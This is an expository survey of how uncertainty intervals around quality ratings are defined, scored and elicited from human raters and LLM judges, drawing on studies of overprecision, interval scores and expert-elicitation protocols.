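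The scores a model gives most often aren't always round numbers. In *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (2026), Claude Haiku 4.5 graded Thai bar-exam essays on a scale with half-point steps. For the 15 essays that human examiners had also graded, it gave only scores of 3.5 and 7.5, while one examiner's scores ranged from 4 to 10. The model's written justifications were coherent legal analyses, so the clustering arose when it turned an assessment into a number.

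The problem also affects probabilities that a model writes out. When Thelwall and Yang asked ChatGPT for the percentage chance of each REF score, more than half of its replies gave the same four percentages (10%, 20%, 40% and 30%), regardless of the article. More than 90% of its actual scores for those articles were 3*.

Human ratings also cluster at a few values. In a pilot for *IntelliAsk* (2026), annotators rated research questions from 1 to 5, and over 85% of their ratings were a 1 or a 5. With a model, though, the probabilities may still distinguish items that receive the same written score. *Data-adaptive Safety Rules for Training Reward Models* (2025) describes a model that mostly answered 0, 0.5 or 1 when asked how well a rule applied to a response. The researchers switched to a yes-or-no question and used the probability of "yes" minus the probability of "no" as the score, which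 can take any value from −1 to 1.

### Does alignment training compress scores?

A common explanation for score compression is alignment training, which turns a language model into an assistant. *Exploring Data Scaling Trends and Effects in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) offers some indirect support, reporting that a model's responses became steadily less varied during one common form of this training. But less varied wording doesn't imply that a model gives good and bad essays similar scores.

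No study seems to have compared a model's quality ratings before and after this training. In the closest comparison, Wu and Shi studied how models rate other people's motives, and their result suggests the opposite.

In a test by Wu and Shi, Gemma 4 12B's scores were more compressed before instruction tuning than after it. The base version, which had only its initial training on text, and the instruction-tuned version both rated motives in short texts from 1 to 6. Some texts stated a motive outright and others stated its opposite. The weighted means for these two groups were 0.45 to 0.50 points apart in the base version and 2.32 to 2.71 points apart in the instruction-tuned version.

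This is weak evidence about quality ratings, because the texts stated the motives plainly, whereas essay quality is open to dispute. The prompts also differed, with the earlier version receiving four example ratings instead of the instruction to answer with a single number.

The result may also reflect the model's uncertainty about how to answer. If a model gives all six digits similar probabilities, its weighted mean will be close to 3.5 for every text. Alignment training could make the model more certain, which would narrow the distribution for each text but move the means for different texts further apart. A proper test of whether alignment training reduces variety would therefore have to measure both effects.

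## What should an interval around a rating contain?

Suppose a reviewer gives a paper 70 out of 100 and adds a 90% interval from 57 to 83. The interval could be meant to contain the score they would give after a month of study, the average score of a large panel, or the score of the next reviewer. An interval that is right for one of these can be far too narrow for another.

### Three kinds of interval

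- A credible interval expresses one rater's belief. The rater thinks that the range contains some quantity with the stated probability.
- A prediction interval is a range for a single future observation, such as the next reviewer's score. A credible interval for a future observation is therefore also a prediction interval.
- A confidence interval describes an average over many items, estimated from a sample. If researchers drew many samples and calculated a 95% confidence interval from each, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true average.

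Papers on LLM judges often report confidence intervals for agreement rates. In *The Alien Space of Science* (2026), a judge and individual experts picked the better of two research reports and agreed 68% of the time, with a 95% confidence interval of 54% to 80%. That interval is wide because the test used few pairs of reports, and it doesn't measure how sure the judge was about any of them.

A confidence interval around an average shrinks as the sample grows, but the range for a single item does not. Reinstein (2025), in *Unjournal data update*, analysed 75 evaluations in which experts stated the tier of journal that should publish a paper and predicted the tier that would, on a scale from 0 to 5. The average difference was −0.03 tiers, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.17 to 0.11. The reported test statistic implies that individual differences had a standard deviation of about 0.6,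 so a 95% range for the difference in one new evaluation would extend about 1.2 tiers in each direction, more than eight times as wide as the confidence interval.

Researchers don't name these intervals consistently. *LLMs are Overconfident* (Epstein, Winnicki and colleagues, 2025) asked models for ranges around their own answers to estimation questions and called them confidence intervals. *QuantSightBench* (Qin and Andriushchenko, 2026) asked for similar ranges around future quantities and called them prediction intervals. Both are credible intervals if we read the ranges as statements of the model's belief.

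### What the interval could be about

Nobody can look up a paper's true quality, so an interval around a rating needs some other target. There are four main candidates.

- **The rater's own settled view.** Lail (2026), in *Decomposing LLM-Judge Uncertainty to Target Expert Labels*, defines this as the score a rater would settle on "given unlimited care". The Unjournal's *Guidelines for evaluators*, written for an organisation that commissions public evaluations of research, go further and ask what the evaluator would choose with complete evidence, knowledge and wisdom. Neither can be observed.
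- **The average of a large panel.** Researchers can estimate this from a sample of raters, but they have to say which panel they mean. In Narayanan's study, the experts' and crowdworkers' average scores for the same summaries were nearly unrelated.
- **Another rater's score.** Anyone can check this by asking one more person.
- **A later outcome**, such as the journal that publishes the paper. This becomes known eventually, but it also depends on luck, connections and where the authors submit.

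An average can also be a poor summary of a panel. If half the raters give a paper 30 and half give it 80, the mean is 55, and an interval from 50 to 60 would contain the mean but none of the ratings. *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (2026) avoids this problem by using the whole distribution of human labels as its target, instead of a hidden true label.

### The same belief with two widths

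Suppose the reviewer whose best estimate is 70 is uncertain about the panel mean, with a standard deviation of 8 points, and individual raters vary around that mean with a standard deviation of 12. If both follow a bell curve, a 90% interval extends 1.645 standard deviations in each direction.

For the panel mean, the interval is 70 ± 1.645 × 8, or about 57 to 83. It is 26 points wide.

Another rater's score varies for both reasons, so the variances add. The standard deviation is √(8² + 12²) = 14.4, and the interval is 70 ± 1.645 × 14.4, or about 46 to 94. It is 47 points wide.

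The 26-point interval contains another rater's score only about 64% of the time, even though it is calibrated for the panel mean. Someone who tested it against other raters would wrongly conclude that the reviewer was overconfident.

Reinstein found that one evaluator's best estimate of a paper's overall quality fell inside a co-evaluator's 90% interval in 64.5% of 76 comparisons. The close match with the example is a coincidence, since nobody knows the true standard deviations for those papers. The evaluators were asked about the paper's true standing, not each other's scores, so we can't conclude from this figure that they were overconfident.

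The choice of target can also change the best estimate. Suppose a reviewer's own opinion of a paper is 90. The reviewer knows that panel means average 60 across papers, with a standard deviation of 10.7, and that individual opinions vary around the panel mean with a standard deviation of 12. The best estimate of this paper's panel mean gives the reviewer's opinion a weight of 10.7² / (10.7² + 12²) = 0.44:

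60 + 0.44 × (90 − 60) = 73

The remaining uncertainty still has a standard deviation of 8, so the 90% interval runs from 60 to 86. It excludes the reviewer's own score because the reviewer thinks the paper deserves a 90 but expects most people to like it less. The weight of 0.44 is also the correlation between two reviewers in this example, close to the 0.46 found at NeurIPS 2014.

Reviewers who ignored this and put a 26-point interval around their own opinions would cover the panel mean only 73% of the time.

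### Coverage and the interval score

Coverage is the share of intervals that contain their target, so 90% intervals should have 90% coverage. It can only be estimated over many items, so the estimate has its own confidence interval. If Reinstein's 76 comparisons are treated as independent, the confidence interval around the 64.5% coverage runs from about 54% to 75%.

Measured coverage also depends on how well researchers know the target. The table shows the coverage they would measure if they checked the calibrated 26-point interval against the average of a small panel whose members are independent of the reviewer.

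| Raters in the average | Coverage of the 26-point interval | Width needed for 90% coverage |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 64% | 47 |
| 3 | 79% | 35 |
| 10 | 86% | 29 |
| Very many | 90% | 26 |

A rater can easily achieve good coverage with useless intervals. A rater who always answers "0 to 100" has 100% coverage. A rater could also get exactly 90% by giving that answer for nine papers out of ten and a range so narrow that it misses for the tenth.

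The interval score, also known as the Winkler score, prevents this by penalising both width and misses. For an interval from l to u with a stated probability of 1 − α, and a true value y, it is

S = (u − l) + (2/α) × (distance from y to the nearest end, if y lies outside)

Lower scores are better. For a 90% interval, α is 0.1, so each point by which the interval misses the true value adds 20 to the score. Suppose a rater states an interval of 60 to 80 and the true value is 85. The width is 20 and the miss is 5 points, so the score is 20 + 20 × 5 = 120. If the true value had been 75, the score would have been 20. An interval of 0 to 100 always scores 100, which is slightly better than the 120 for missing by 5 points.

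Qin and Andriushchenko describe the interval score as proper, which means that forecasters get the best expected score by reporting what they believe. For example, raising the upper end of an interval by one point always adds 1 to the width, but it reduces the penalty by 20 if the true value lies above the new end. Raising it is therefore worthwhile if the chance of that is more than 1 in 20. The best upper end is where the rater believes there is a 5% chance of a higher true value, and the best lower end is where there is a 5% chance of a lower one, which leaves 90% in between. A rater who states a narrower interval to seem confident, or a wider one to be safe, should expect a worse score.

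The Unjournal requests the shortest interval with a 90% probability, which can differ from this one. The two are the same when the rater's belief is symmetrical. For an outstanding paper, the belief may be bunched near 100 with a long tail below, and the shortest interval would then lie higher on the scale.

Honesty is only defined relative to a target. The next table gives the expected scores of the two intervals from the example.

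| Interval | Coverage of panel mean | Score for panel mean | Coverage of another rater | Score for another rater |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 57 to 83 | 90% | 33 | 64% | 83 |
| 46 to 94 | 99.7% | 48 | 90% | 59 |

Each interval scores better than the other on its own target. Comparing people with models would therefore be unfair if the people had described the panel mean and the models had predicted another rater's rating.

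### Uncertainty and legitimate disagreement

The standard deviations of 8 and 12 in the example have different causes. Lail splits the variance of the next rating into three parts:

variance of next rating = inconsistency within raters + disagreement between raters + uncertainty about the panel mean

In the example, the first two parts add up to 12² = 144 and the last is 8² = 64. More ratings reduce only the last part. Three more would cut it to 27 and narrow the interval for the panel mean from 26 points to 17. The interval for another rater's score would shrink only from 47 to 43, and no number of ratings could bring it below 39.

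Separating the first two parts requires the same people to rate the same paper again. With one rating per person, an erratic rater looks the same as one with an unusual opinion.

Lail found that a program can separate a judge's ignorance from disagreement, at least with dice, where the right answers were known. GPT-5.6 Terra read descriptions of 500 three-sided dice and predicted how often each side would come up, with up to ten actual rolls standing in for human labels. A statistical model then estimated ignorance and the variability of the rolls for each die. Its estimate of ignorance had a rank correlation of 0.66 with the actual error and 0.08 with the true variability. Its estimate of variability correlated at 0.45 with the true variability and −0.12 with the error.

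Some disagreement between people is legitimate. He et al. argue that subjective criteria, such as how well a commit message explains a change, may have no single correct rating.

A single rater may also consider several ratings correct when the criteria have more than one valid interpretation. Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025) call this rating indeterminacy in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*. Most studies require raters to pick one option, which they call forced choice. Their alternative is a response set, in which raters mark every option they find reasonable.

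Forced choice can make a model seem to disagree with people when it only chooses differently in cases where either answer is acceptable. Suppose people must answer "yes" or "no" when asked whether a comment is toxic. Only "yes" is reasonable to 30% of them, only "no" is reasonable to another 30%, and the remaining 40% could accept either. If everyone in the last group picks "no", 30% of the answers are "yes". A model with the same mix of views might pick "yes" whenever it could accept either, and so answer "yes" 70% of the time.

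Guerdan and colleagues prove that researchers can't recover response sets from forced choices alone, even if raters never make mistakes, unless the form has an option for every combination of answers. Here, adding a "maybe" option for raters who accept both answers would be enough. In simulations for an early version of the paper, one rating per item on such a form was as useful for choosing a judge as three on a form with missing options. The final version covers 11 real rating tasks and nine commercial models. Judges selected with forced-choice ratings performed up to 31% worse than those selected with response sets.

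A rater who gives the interval "60 to 80" may mean that one score is right and they don't know which, or that any score in that range would be defensible. Only the first is a credible interval. A range of defensible scores has no probability attached, and the rater might not be able to narrow it by reading the paper more carefully.

### Can models predict how much people will disagree?

An interval for another rater's score should be wider for a paper that raters disagree on than for one they agree on. A judge can only adjust the width this way if it can distinguish between the two kinds of paper.

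Models do show more uncertainty where people disagree. In *How Do LLMs Understand Legal Philosophy?* (2026), models were less certain about questions on which three annotators had split. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) reports that, on texts that divide people, models also disagree more with one another and most are more sensitive to small changes in the prompt.

However, the relationship is weak. Ni, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *Can Reasoning Help Large Language Models Capture Human Annotator Disagreement?*, gave models the annotators' guidelines and asked what share of people would say yes to a question, such as whether a post contains hate speech. If a share p says yes, the variance of the answers is p(1 − p), which is 0 when everyone agrees and 0.25 when people split evenly. The table shows the correlation between the predicted and human variance, averaged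 over models with 8 billion to 671 billion parameters. The last column is for DeBERTa, a much smaller model trained on thousands of human ratings for each task.

| Question | Direct answer | Step-by-step prompt | Reasoning models | Trained on human ratings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hate speech | 0.36 | 0.36 | 0.37 | 0.55 |
| Negative emotion | 0.34 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.53 |
| Positive emotion | 0.18 | 0.19 | 0.24 | 0.34 |
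| Ambiguous emotion | 0.10 | 0.12 | 0.12 | 0.29 |
| More helpful chatbot answer | 0.14 | 0.18 | 0.14 | 0.02 |

The last row is closest to what an LLM judge usually does. Even training on human ratings failed there, so the text of the answers may contain little information about who will disagree.

In 95% of comparisons, asking for the share directly predicted the variance better than sampling ten answers and counting them. Sampling was usually better at predicting the majority's answer, which suggests that the two tasks require different methods. Inoshita, Zhou and colleagues (2026) also warn in *LLMs Capture Emotion Labels, Not Emotion Uncertainty* that variation between a model's samples has a different origin from disagreement between people. They collected 40 answers from each of four models for each of 2,000 Reddit comments. The spread of a model's answers had a rank correlation of only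 0.20 to 0.24 with the spread of human answers. The human spread was a noisy measure because three to five people had labelled each comment, but a small model trained on the task still reached 0.47.

Ni and colleagues also tested items on which between a third and a half of people were in the minority. For these, someone who always answered "50%" would never be wrong by more than 17 percentage points. Without example ratings in the prompt, the models' average errors were between 19 and 29 points, though they had no information that the items were disputed. Reasoning models, which developers train on problems with checkable answers, did worse than ordinary models in 82% of comparisons. In a sample of 40 cases that Ni and colleagues read, the reasoning model usually assumed that everyone would apply the guidelines the same way, while the ordinary model considered people's different backgrounds.

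Newer models have not solved the problem. Lail had GPT-5.6 Terra predict how 100 annotators had labelled each of 3,113 sentence pairs, based on whether the first sentence implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. The predictions put the equivalent of roughly 24 of the 100 annotators in the wrong category, about three times the error that sampling noise among the annotators would explain. Yet the model's stated confidence averaged above 90 out of 100. Its predictions still had some value, since the statistical model gave each one about as much weight as five human labels.

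A model can also be well calibrated in the usual sense and still fail to predict disagreement. Ni and colleagues give the example of an item on which people split 60 to 40. If a model predicts the majority's answer with 100% confidence, that confidence is right for the majority label but doesn't reflect the 40% of people who disagree.

A judge that can't predict disagreement has to give every paper an interval of the same width. Suppose raters vary with a standard deviation of 6 on half of the papers and 16 on the other half, which averages out to about the 12 in the earlier example. The 47-point interval would still cover another rater's score 90% of the time overall, but it would do so 98% of the time on the papers raters agree about and 82% of the time on the disputed ones.

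## How are intervals elicited from people, and how accurate are they?

People's intervals are usually too narrow. Psychologists established this by asking people for intervals on questions with known answers, such as the length of a river, and counting how many contained the truth. *The Trouble With Overconfidence* (Moore and Healy, 2008) reports that people's 90% intervals contain the correct answer less than half the time, and calls this form of overconfidence overprecision.

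The best-known early evidence comes from *A progress report on the training of probability assessors* (Alpert and Raiffa, 1982), which circulated as a draft from 1969. The subjects were Harvard students who already knew the basics of decision analysis. For each of ten unknown quantities, a student gave a middle estimate, the two ends of a 50% interval and two extremes. Four groups received different descriptions of the extremes. Lichtenstein, Fischhoff and Phillips (1976) report the results in *Calibration of Probabilities*, a review of this early research.

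| Description of the two extremes | Share of true values that should lie outside | Share that did |
|---|---|---|
| 1% chance of a value beyond each extreme | 2% | 46% |
| 0.1% chance of a value beyond each extreme | 0.2% | 40% |
| "Minimum possible" and "maximum possible" value | Not stated | 47% |
| "Astonishingly low" and "astonishingly high" value | Not stated | 38% |

The 50% intervals were too narrow as well. About twice as many true values fell outside them as inside.

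People's intervals can be too narrow even when they have relevant data at hand. In a 1973 study that Lichtenstein and colleagues describe, 31 people estimated quantities such as the consumer price index with years of past figures in front of them. Their 98% intervals missed 42% of the true values. On 11 of the 14 questions, an interval from the lowest to the highest past figure would always have contained the true value.

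### Asking for each end separately

A rater can state an 80% interval in one answer, such as "between 55 and 80", or in two, by first giving a number that the true value has a 90% chance of exceeding and then a number that it has a 90% chance of falling below. Both methods leave a 10% chance at each end, so they should produce the same interval.

Soll and Klayman (2004), in *Overconfidence in Interval Estimates*, found that people were more overconfident when they gave an interval as a single range than when they gave its two ends separately. In one such comparison, reported in an essay co-written by the philosopher Matthew Mandelkern, people's 80% intervals contained the truth 39% of the time when they gave a range and 57% of the time when they gave the ends separately.

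*Effect of confidence interval construction on judgment accuracy* (2020) reports Soll and Klayman's explanation that people draw on more evidence when asked for the two ends of an interval in separate questions. A reviewer will look for a paper's weaknesses when asked for a score it almost certainly exceeds, and for its strengths when asked for a score it almost certainly falls below. When asked for the whole interval in a single question, the reviewer can settle on a best estimate and add a little on either side.

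Separate questions don't always make intervals more accurate. In *A simple remedy for overprecision in judgment* (Haran, Moore and Morewedge, 2010), 103 people predicted the high temperature in Pittsburgh a month ahead. Their 90% intervals contained the actual temperature 74% of the time with either form of question. The separate questions produced wider intervals on average, 33°F against 24°F, but much of the difference came from eight people who gave very extreme values.

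### The four-step question

Most procedures fix the probability and ask the rater for a matching interval. Speirs-Bridge, Fidler and colleagues (2010), in *Reducing Overconfidence in the Interval Judgments of Experts*, reverse this by asking for the probability last:

1. Realistically, what is the lowest value?
2. Realistically, what is the highest value?
3. What is your best guess?
4. How confident are you that the interval you gave contains the true value?

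Experts choose different confidence levels, so their intervals must be converted to the same level before they can be compared. A common rule scales each side of the interval in proportion to the confidence level. Suppose a reviewer gives a best guess of 70 and a range of 62 to 80, with 60% confidence. To get an 80% interval, the rule multiplies the distances of 8 and 10 points by 80/60, which gives about 59 to 83. If the reviewer's belief followed a bell curve, the correct factor would be 1.52 instead of 1.33, and the interval would run from about 58 to 85. The proportional rule therefore makes intervals slightly too narrow when it raises the confidence level.

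Speirs-Bridge and colleagues tested the procedure on 79 experts in three studies. Epidemiologists and public health experts estimated rates of infectious disease, and ecologists and biologists estimated populations of marine invertebrates. Overall, 80% intervals contained the truth 68% of the time. That hit rate is much better than those in earlier research, but the earlier studies used other people and other questions. In the two studies that support a direct comparison, the four-step question reduced overconfidence by 0.61 standard deviations relative to a version with a fixed confidence level. The 95% confidence interval runs from 0.04 to 1.18, so the true reduction could be tiny.

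### Spreading probability over bins

In the bin method, the form divides the whole scale into ranges, and the rater states the probability that the true value lies in each. The form requires the probabilities to add up to 100%. Hu and Simmons (2023), in *Does Constructing a Belief Distribution Truly Reduce Overconfidence?*, give an example of a completed form:

| Range | 41–50 | 51–60 | 61–70 | 71–80 |
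|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability | 8% | 23% | 48% | 21% |

A program turns these answers into an interval. It starts with the most probable bin, 61–70, and adds the more probable neighbour, 51–60, for a total of 71%. To reach 90%, it adds about nine tenths of the 71–80 bin, which supplies the remaining 19 percentage points. The resulting 90% interval runs from about 50 to 79, and the rater never had to think about 90%.

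Haran and colleagues developed this version of the method and compared it with ordinary 90% intervals in three experiments.

| Quantity | Hit rate of ordinary 90% intervals | Hit rate of 90% intervals from bins |
|---|---|---|
| Temperature in Pittsburgh a month ahead | 74% | 88% |
| Temperature in Washington, DC, a month ahead | 29% | 74% |
| Years when US presidents were first elected | 54% | 77% |

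The hit rate of ordinary intervals fell from 74% to 29% between two very similar questions. In a temperature experiment, everyone predicted much the same weather, so their intervals tended to hit or miss together. The third experiment is more informative because 334 people answered questions about 16 presidents whose election years were spread across the twentieth century.

An older study, included in the review by Lichtenstein and colleagues, used the idea behind this method. It asked some people for the values that matched given probabilities and others for the probabilities of given values. The implied 98% intervals missed the true value 34% of the time in the first group and 5% of the time in the second.

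Hu and Simmons doubted that wider intervals meant less confidence. People who see a bin on a form may feel they should put a few percent in it, even if they think that outcome is impossible. So they asked everyone the same question about confidence, whether or not they had filled in bins. In one experiment, 583 American football fans predicted how many points a team would score. On average, the fans gave their predictions a 60% chance of being within five points, but only 38% of the predictions were that close. Filling in bins raised the stated chance by about 4 percentage points compared with giving only a prediction.

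Across ten experiments with 11,157 people, Hu and Simmons found that asking people to distribute probabilities across bins usually increased their confidence and sometimes had no effect on it. They suggest that distributing probabilities around a prediction reinforces belief in it. The bins still produced wider intervals than direct questions in most of the experiments that measured width.

In the presidents experiment, people who had used bins later gave ordinary intervals averaging 20.8 years wide, compared with 15.6 years for people who hadn't. Haran and colleagues took this further benefit as a sign that bins change how people think about uncertainty. Hu and Simmons found no such effect in what they consider a cleaner test.

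For someone who only needs intervals that contain the truth, the extra width is useful whatever its cause. But the width also depends on the number of bins in the form. When Haran and colleagues doubled that number, people put probability in an average of 6.4 bins instead of 4.2. This increase didn't make up for the smaller bins, so their intervals became narrower even though their knowledge was the same. Two groups of raters can therefore be compared only if they used the same bins.

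### Discussion in groups

In the IDEA protocol (investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate), a group of experts answers the four-step question twice. Each expert first answers alone. A facilitator then shows the group all the answers without names, and the experts discuss their evidence and check that they understand the question the same way. Finally, each expert revises their answer in private, and the facilitator combines the revised answers, usually by averaging.

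Hemming and colleagues (2018), in *Eliciting improved quantitative judgements using the IDEA protocol*, tested the protocol on 14 future events on Australia's Great Barrier Reef. They randomly assigned 76 participants to eight groups. The groups' combined answers were almost always better than individuals', and discussion improved the answers further.

Combining people's intervals can help even without discussion. Park and Budescu (2015), in *Aggregating multiple probability intervals to improve calibration*, reanalysed two earlier collections of intervals and found that several simple rules for combining them reduced overconfidence. Suppose three reviewers give intervals of 60–70, 68–80 and 50–62. Averaging the lower ends and the upper ends gives 59–71, which is no wider than a typical reviewer's interval but has a more reliable centre, because individual errors partly cancel. Taking the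 lowest and highest ends gives 50–80, which is much more likely to contain the true value but much less precise.

Averaging can't remove an error that everyone shares, and discussion may spread errors from one person to another. The experts in Narayanan's study agreed much more closely after seeing one another's scores, but that doesn't show that they became more accurate.

### Weighting experts by their test results

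Roger Cooke's classical model gives more weight to experts who do well on test questions whose answers only the organiser knows. For each question, an expert states the values that they think the true answer has a 5%, 50% and 95% chance of falling below. These three values divide the scale into four bands, which should contain 5%, 45%, 45% and 5% of the true answers.

An expert's weight is the product of two scores. One rewards narrow distributions. The other measures calibration through the statistic

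2N × Σ s ln(s / p)

where N is the number of questions, s is the share of true answers in a band, p is the share that should be there, and the sum runs over the four bands. For a calibrated expert, this statistic roughly follows a chi-squared distribution with three degrees of freedom. The calibration score is the probability that such an expert would do at least this badly by chance. The next table applies the formula to two invented experts who answer 20 questions.

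| | Lowest band | Second | Third | Highest band | Calibration score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected answers | 1 | 9 | 9 | 1 | |
| Expert A | 2 | 8 | 8 | 2 | 0.62 |
| Expert B | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 0.0001 |

Expert A's 90% intervals contain the truth 80% of the time, and Expert B's 50% of the time. Before applying a second score, which rewards narrower intervals, A's weight is about 4,500 times B's. Even if B's narrower intervals triple that second score, B has almost no influence on the result. Because a 50% hit rate is common for 90% intervals, many experts are in effect ignored under this weighting method.

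Colson and Cooke (2017), in *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment*, compared these performance weights with equal weights in 33 studies. The performance weights did better in 32 studies when they were set and tested on the same questions, but in 26 when they were tested on held-back questions. The remaining advantage came from narrower distributions, since calibration on the held-back questions was worse than with equal weights. The method also needs test questions with known answers, which don't exist for the quality of research papers.

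### Why people give narrow intervals

People may give narrow intervals because they are trying to be informative. A friend who asks when you will arrive would probably prefer "between six and half past" to "between noon and midnight", even if you turn up at twenty to seven. In *Graininess of Judgment Under Uncertainty*, Yaniv and Foster (1995) describe this as a trade-off between accuracy and informativeness, which they studied by having people rank estimates by preference. Yaniv and Foster (1997) argue that judging an interval only by its hit rate neglects the people who use it.

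The interval score shows how large the effect of such a preference could be. For a 90% interval, the score applies a penalty of 20 for each point by which the interval misses the truth. A rater who acts as if the penalty were 4 does best with an interval that leaves a 25% chance beyond each end. That interval contains the truth half the time, which is close to what people achieve.

Another explanation is that the requested probability has little effect on the interval's width. In *When 90% confidence intervals are 50% certain*, Teigen and Jørgensen (2005) found that people gave about equally wide intervals whether they were aiming for high or low confidence. When asked how likely their own 90% intervals were to contain the truth, people sometimes said 50% or less. Budescu and Du (2007) found that 90% intervals were too narrow, 70% intervals about right and 50% intervals too wide, as we would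 expect if people give similar intervals whatever the requested probability. In Alpert and Raiffa's study, asking people to be 99.9% sure of each bound instead of 99% hardly reduced how often the truth fell outside the interval.

This suggests that much of the apparent overconfidence comes from how the question is asked. Suppose people's 90% intervals contain the truth 40% of the time, but they would put the chance at 50%. Then 40 of the 50 points of apparent overconfidence arise because people gave narrower intervals than they were asked for, and only 10 because they overestimated their accuracy. The four-step question avoids the 40-point error by asking people how sure they are of an interval they have already given. The 12 points of overconfidence that Speirs-Bridge and colleagues still found would then be closer to the experts' real error.

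Other evidence suggests that people do believe in their narrow intervals. Lichtenstein and colleagues describe an experiment in which six people divided each scale into three parts that they considered equally likely to contain the true value. When offered bets a few days later, they strongly preferred the middle part. If they had deliberately made it too narrow, they should have preferred the outer parts. In another study, rewarding people with course credit did not change the number of misses. Six people are too few to be conclusive, but a wish to be informative is unlikely to fully explain the narrow intervals.

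### Intervals for judgements of quality

These experiments used quantities with known answers, which ratings of quality lack. The repliCATS project, based at the University of Melbourne, asked researchers for the probability that a replication of a published study would find a statistically significant effect in the same direction, which can at least sometimes be checked. The researchers worked in small groups under a version of the IDEA protocol. For each claim, they gave a lower bound, an upper bound and a best estimate, discussed their reasons and then revised their answers.

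*Predicting reliability through structured expert elicitation with the repliCATS process* (Fraser et al., 2023) reports that the groups' combined estimates correctly classified 84% of claims in a validation study. If one claim that replicated and one that did not were drawn at random, the claim that replicated would have the higher estimate 94% of the time.

Those results concern the best estimates. The intervals are harder to check because they surround a probability, while a replication either succeeds or fails. An interval of 50% to 80% contains neither 0% nor 100%, so researchers can't calculate the usual hit rate, which is how often intervals contain the true value. They can still use the widths, for example by giving more weight to people with narrower intervals, but this improves the average only if those people know more.

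Survey researchers have tried asking for a range instead of a single rating. In *Capturing richer information* (2022), Ellerby, Wagner and Broomell had respondents draw an ellipse along a continuous scale, so one mark recorded both a position and a width. The widths changed in response to experimental changes that should affect them. The intervals were well calibrated when they represented values that really did vary, but too narrow, as in earlier research, when they represented uncertainty about one correct value.

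In peer review, therefore, the usual findings about overconfidence probably apply to a 90% interval for a paper's one right score, which The Unjournal asks its evaluators for, but may not apply to a range of defensible scores.

### What feedback improves

Training makes people's intervals miss less often, but they usually still miss too often. The table shows how often 98% intervals missed before and after feedback in studies that Lichtenstein and colleagues review. A calibrated rater's intervals would miss 2% of the time.

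| Participants | Misses before feedback | Misses after feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Harvard business students, after one round | 39% | 23% |
| Harvard students from other departments, after one round | 21% | 9% |
| University students, fourth session | 39% | 12% |
| Another group, fifth session | 32% | 20% |
| Another group, sixth session | 46% | 24% |

Alpert and Raiffa told the Harvard students how they had done and urged them to set their extreme values further apart. The students could therefore have improved by widening every interval, without learning which of their estimates were unreliable.

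Kelly and Mandel (2024) tested this possibility in *The effect of calibration training on the calibration of intelligence analysts' judgments*. Seventy Canadian intelligence analysts took a three-to-four-hour commercial course that combined practice questions and feedback with techniques such as imagining why an answer might be wrong. Before and after the course, they gave 90% intervals for city populations and answered true-or-false questions about which of two cities was larger.

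Across the two tests, the analysts' intervals contained the true population about 56% of the time, and this share was much higher after the course than before. On the true-or-false questions, the analysts were already less confident than their accuracy justified, and after the course they were even less confident. Analysts who improved more on one task did not tend to improve more on the other. Kelly and Mandel conclude that the course mainly lowered confidence and didn't teach the analysts to judge when they were likely to be wrong. The study had no untrained group for comparison, so practice alone might explain some of the change.

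After the course, the analysts gave slightly narrower intervals for cities they knew better, and those intervals were slightly less likely to contain the true population. *Overconfidence over the lifespan* describes a similar pattern among experts, whose predictions are more accurate than novices' but also more precise, so the two groups are often about equally overconfident.

Weather forecasters are the best-known exception. In two studies by Murphy and Winkler in the 1970s, forecasters' 75% intervals for the next day's high temperature missed 27% and 21% of the time, close to the ideal of 25%. Forecasters make similar predictions every day and soon learn the result. But Lichtenstein and colleagues describe forecasters whose 98% intervals missed 30% of the time. They also describe an expert on cinema attendance who made 175 predictions over more than a year, learned each result and improved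 only in the first few days.

Raters could instead widen their intervals by a fixed factor. The blog post *An idea for getting approximately calibrated 50% subjective probability ranges* (2025) starts from Alpert and Raiffa's finding that people's 50% intervals contain the truth about 33% of the time. On a bell curve, the middle 33% extends 0.43 standard deviations from the centre and the middle 50% extends 0.67, so the post recommends multiplying the width of the first interval that comes to mind by about 1.5. A reviewer whose first thought is 65 to 75 would report 62.5 to 77.5.

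The rule works only if the first interval is as narrow as most people's. A reviewer who has already allowed for overconfidence would widen the interval twice. Alpert and Raiffa warned against a uniform correction because the error varies a lot between people and between questions. To find the right correction for a reviewer, a journal would need many of that reviewer's past intervals and something to check them against. It could check them against other reviewers' scores if the reviewer had been asked to predict those scores.

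## How are intervals obtained from a model, and how often are they right?

Language models usually give intervals that are too narrow, as people do. Qin and Andriushchenko asked 11 models for 90% intervals on 1,000 forecasting questions, and the best model's intervals contained the true value 79% of the time. In *Bayesian Elicitation with LLMs*, Hobor, Brcic and colleagues (2026) asked 11 models for 95% intervals around population statistics and found that the intervals contained the true value between 9% and 44% of the time.

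In both tests, the models wrote out the bounds themselves. Researchers can also build an interval from a model's token probabilities, its repeated answers or its internal states.

| Method | Access needed | Cost per item |
|---|---|---|
| Asking for the bounds in words | Any model | One answer |
| Smallest set of scores by token probability | Token probabilities | One answer |
| Quantiles of repeated answers | Any model | About 20 answers or more |
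| Quantiles read from internal states | The model's activations | One reading of the input, after costly training |

### Asking for the bounds

To get an interval, researchers prompt the model for a lower and an upper bound at a stated confidence level, often with a best estimate. A program extracts the numbers from the reply. These numbers need not match the probabilities the model assigns to its possible answers, so the interval is only a statement about uncertainty, like an interval given by a person.

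The prompt has to state the confidence level. When Qin and Andriushchenko left it out, coverage fell from 75.3% to 68.2% for GPT-5.4 and from 73.6% to 67.0% for Claude Opus 4.6. Models also add ranges unprompted, without stating a confidence level. Asked to forecast the population of Montreal in 2027, GPT-5.1 added a "plausible range" of 4.52 to 4.96 million. Nobody can check that range for calibration without knowing how often such ranges should be right.

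### Adding up token probabilities

A score-token distribution already gives a probability for each score, so a program can turn it into an interval. Epstein and colleagues do this in three steps:

1. Ask for a single whole number, record the probabilities of the most likely first tokens and rescale them to add up to 1.
2. Starting with the most likely number, add numbers to a set until their total probability reaches the target level.
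3. Report the lowest and highest numbers in the set.

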